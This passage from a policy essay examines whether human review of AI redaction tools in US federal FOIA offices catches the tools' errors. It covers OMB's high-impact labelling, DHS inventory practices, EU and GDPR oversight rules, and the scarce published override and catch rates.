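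Other scholars accept much of the evidence but would keep the human check. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux distinguishes oversight that is part of making a decision from oversight that corrects it afterwards. An analyst who has to accept each redaction provides the first kind, and an auditor who samples released files provides the second. Laux proposes principles for both that assume overseers will sometimes fail, such as requiring them to give reasons, making decisions collectively and letting others review those decisions. On this view, an agency shouldn't rely on its analysts unless someone also checks their work.

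Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that, besides catching errors, people can take responsibility, explain decisions and treat those affected with respect. These reasons for involving a person apply well to FOIA, where a requester can appeal to an official and the agency has to defend its redactions to a judge. They are good reasons to keep a person in the process, but they don't support the claim that the person stops the AI's errors.

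Green's worry about blame is the hardest to answer. If an analyst approves a wrong redaction that the AI recommended, the records will list the decision as the analyst's, and the agency can truthfully say that no machine withheld anything.

### How human review keeps a tool off the strict list

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for AI in US agencies. Most of the requirements in its April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, apply to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

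An agency has to test a high-impact tool before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide for human oversight, and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. None of the requirements apply to tools that aren't labelled high-impact. DHS has labelled its planned redaction tool "not-high impact", and FedAgent lists the FBI's redaction tools among its low-impact uses.

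There is a case for these labels, because a tool that finds phone numbers for an analyst to confirm usually has little to do with rights or safety, and a small FOIA office would struggle with the paperwork. The case is weaker for a tool that proposes which passages to withhold from a requester with a legal right to them, or one that can expose a witness's address by failing to flag it.

DHS may have given the redaction tool this label because a person reviews its output. Just Security examined an earlier DHS inventory, made under a previous version of the rules that also used the phrase "a principal basis" as a test. In many cases, DHS appeared to have concluded that a tool did not affect rights if a person reviewed its output. Just Security argues that the phrase covers any important factor in a decision, even if it isn't the main one. If DHS reasoned the same way about the redaction tool,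 the promise of human review exempted it from rules that would have required evidence of how well it works.

DHS does not always treat manual review as enough to keep a tool from being labelled high-impact. Its *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025 includes a CBP tool that analyses social media and passes what it finds to an officer for manual review. According to the entry, the output is not the sole basis for any decision, but the department still labels the tool high-impact.

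Federal AI inventories give outsiders little help in checking whether a person reviews every AI recommendation. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than double the 1,757 reported the year before. According to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register compiled from what agencies report about themselves, 445 of them, or about one in eight, are labeled high-impact. For each required safeguard, roughly seven in ten agencies had reported nothing. A blank field may mean that the agency did the work but didn't report it.

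Agencies' AI inventories can list ordinary commercial software with almost no detail. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report such products together, on the grounds that listing every instance is impracticable. On an earlier inventory page, DHS (2025) described RelativityOne as a platform that several parts of the department use to review documents for litigation and FOIA. FedScoop found that the newer consolidated list describes it as a knowledge retrieval system and includes nothing about risk management. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute told FedScoop that the list omits the description most likely to trigger a high-impact review, which is that the software can code documents independently.

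DHS's entries also deserve some caution. Its inspector general found that the department had no formal process to review and validate the data in its AI reporting, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that the department seemed to make heavy use of a procedure for declaring that a tool presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact. FedScoop also found that, in a later update, DHS deleted the risk-management information for one tool labeled high-impact.

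Even if HHS had labeled its pilot high-impact, the minimum requirements would not necessarily have applied, because OMB exempts high-impact pilots that are limited in scale and duration. Agencies are still supposed to apply the requirements to pilots "where practicable".

The FOIA Advisory Committee could have filled part of this gap, but its 2026 report does not recommend that agencies test AI tools or measure how well staff check them. Seven of its 11 recommendations are addressed to Congress, on matters such as funding, a specialised FOIA court and the regular publication of request logs. The only one addressed to agencies is to match staff and technology to their workload. The committee asked FOIA professionals about AI in its survey, but only about requests that members of the public had written with it. Its priorities are understandable in a year when its own members were losing their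 jobs, and more staff would improve human review more than most rules could.

### European rules on human oversight

European law is more explicit about the problem. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware of this bias, understand the system's limits, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The agencies' argument assumes nearly the same conditions that the law requires providers and these organisations to put in place.

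Records review mostly falls outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit, public benefits, policing, border control and the work of courts, but not answering requests for public records. Its introductory recitals also exclude purely administrative support for courts, such as anonymising judicial documents, which is close to redaction. A redaction tool could still come under the Act if an authority used the same system for a listed purpose. An amendment postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

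Data-protection law applies more broadly but requires less. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article covers only decisions with such effects, so Chen's description of it as making human involvement the default is somewhat too strong. European regulators have advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2025 the UK Parliament put a similar idea into statute by defining a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement.

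These rules don't fit records review well. Someone who asks for her own file and receives it full of automatic redactions could argue that a decision made by software alone had limited her right of access. A witness whose address a tool left visible would find it harder to call this a "decision" about him, because the software failed to detect the address. He would do better to rely on the GDPR's general duties to keep personal data secure and accurate. Article 22 offers little to a journalist who asks for a ministry's emails, since the redactions are not decisions about her.

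An office could also meet the standard for meaningful involvement and still miss most of the errors, because the standard covers who took part in the decision and what powers that person had. It doesn't require the office to count the errors that person caught.

### What agencies have published

Three figures would help an outsider judge this claim. The override rate is the share of the AI's suggestions that reviewers reject, and the catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that they correct. Sample results show how many errors remained after review.

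| Project | Override rate | Catch rate | Sample results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State Department cables | 42% of a sample of "keep classified" decisions, at most 0.5% of "declassify" decisions | None | Reviewers agreed with 99.5% of 2,037 decisions to declassify |
| HHS pilot | None | None | "<5% error rate"; no personal details missed in the pages people checked |
| Justice Department, Epstein files | None | None | Sampled, but no error rate published |
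| CBP, Google tool | None found | None found | None found |
| Homeland Security, redaction tool | None found | None found | None found |
| Interior, Microsoft tools | None found | None found | None found |
| Justice Department, Veritone tools | None found | None found | None found |

DHS had not yet deployed its redaction tool when it published the inventory entry, so it could not have had override figures, though it could have had test results. It is uncertain how much the reviewers of the Epstein files used AI. No agency appears to have published a catch rate for any tool.

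HHS deserves credit for publishing figures, but its main one, a 5% error rate, is close to meaningless without a definition. On the 13,089 pages, it could mean 55 documents or 654 pages containing an error, or about 7,400 wrong redactions. The department also doesn't say whether an unnecessary redaction counts as an error. Its only other claim about accuracy concerns personal details left visible. That is at best half of the question, because an office that releases records under a programme called Radical Transparency also needs to avoid redacting too much.

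The claim about missed details also depends on how many pages people checked. If they checked a random 300 pages and found no exposed details, up to 1% of pages could still expose one, or about 130 pages in that test. If they checked 3,000 and found none, the limit falls to about 13 pages. Both limits assume that the checkers would have noticed every exposed detail, but people who check a machine's marks often miss some.

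Agencies may resist publishing more. FedScoop obtained CBP's model cards for two AI systems unrelated to redaction. Developers write these documents to describe what a model is for and how well it performs. CBP had blacked out almost everything, including one model's performance, under the FOIA exemption for law-enforcement techniques, and said the details could reveal the models' weaknesses. That's a serious concern for a system that looks for forged passports, because a forger could exploit those weaknesses. It hardly applies to a tool that redacts old emails, because few people would benefit from knowing that the tool misses, for example, one phone number in fifty.

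Agencies could estimate their catch rate from data they already hold. Review software can log each rejected suggestion, and a blind expert can judge a random sample of the AI's original suggestions to estimate how many were wrong. Suppose the expert found that 5% of HHS's 148,813 redactions were wrong, about 7,400, and the log showed that analysts had rejected 1,500. Even if every rejection was correct, the analysts would have caught only about a fifth of the wrong redactions, though the 1% rejection rate alone could make the tool look excellent.
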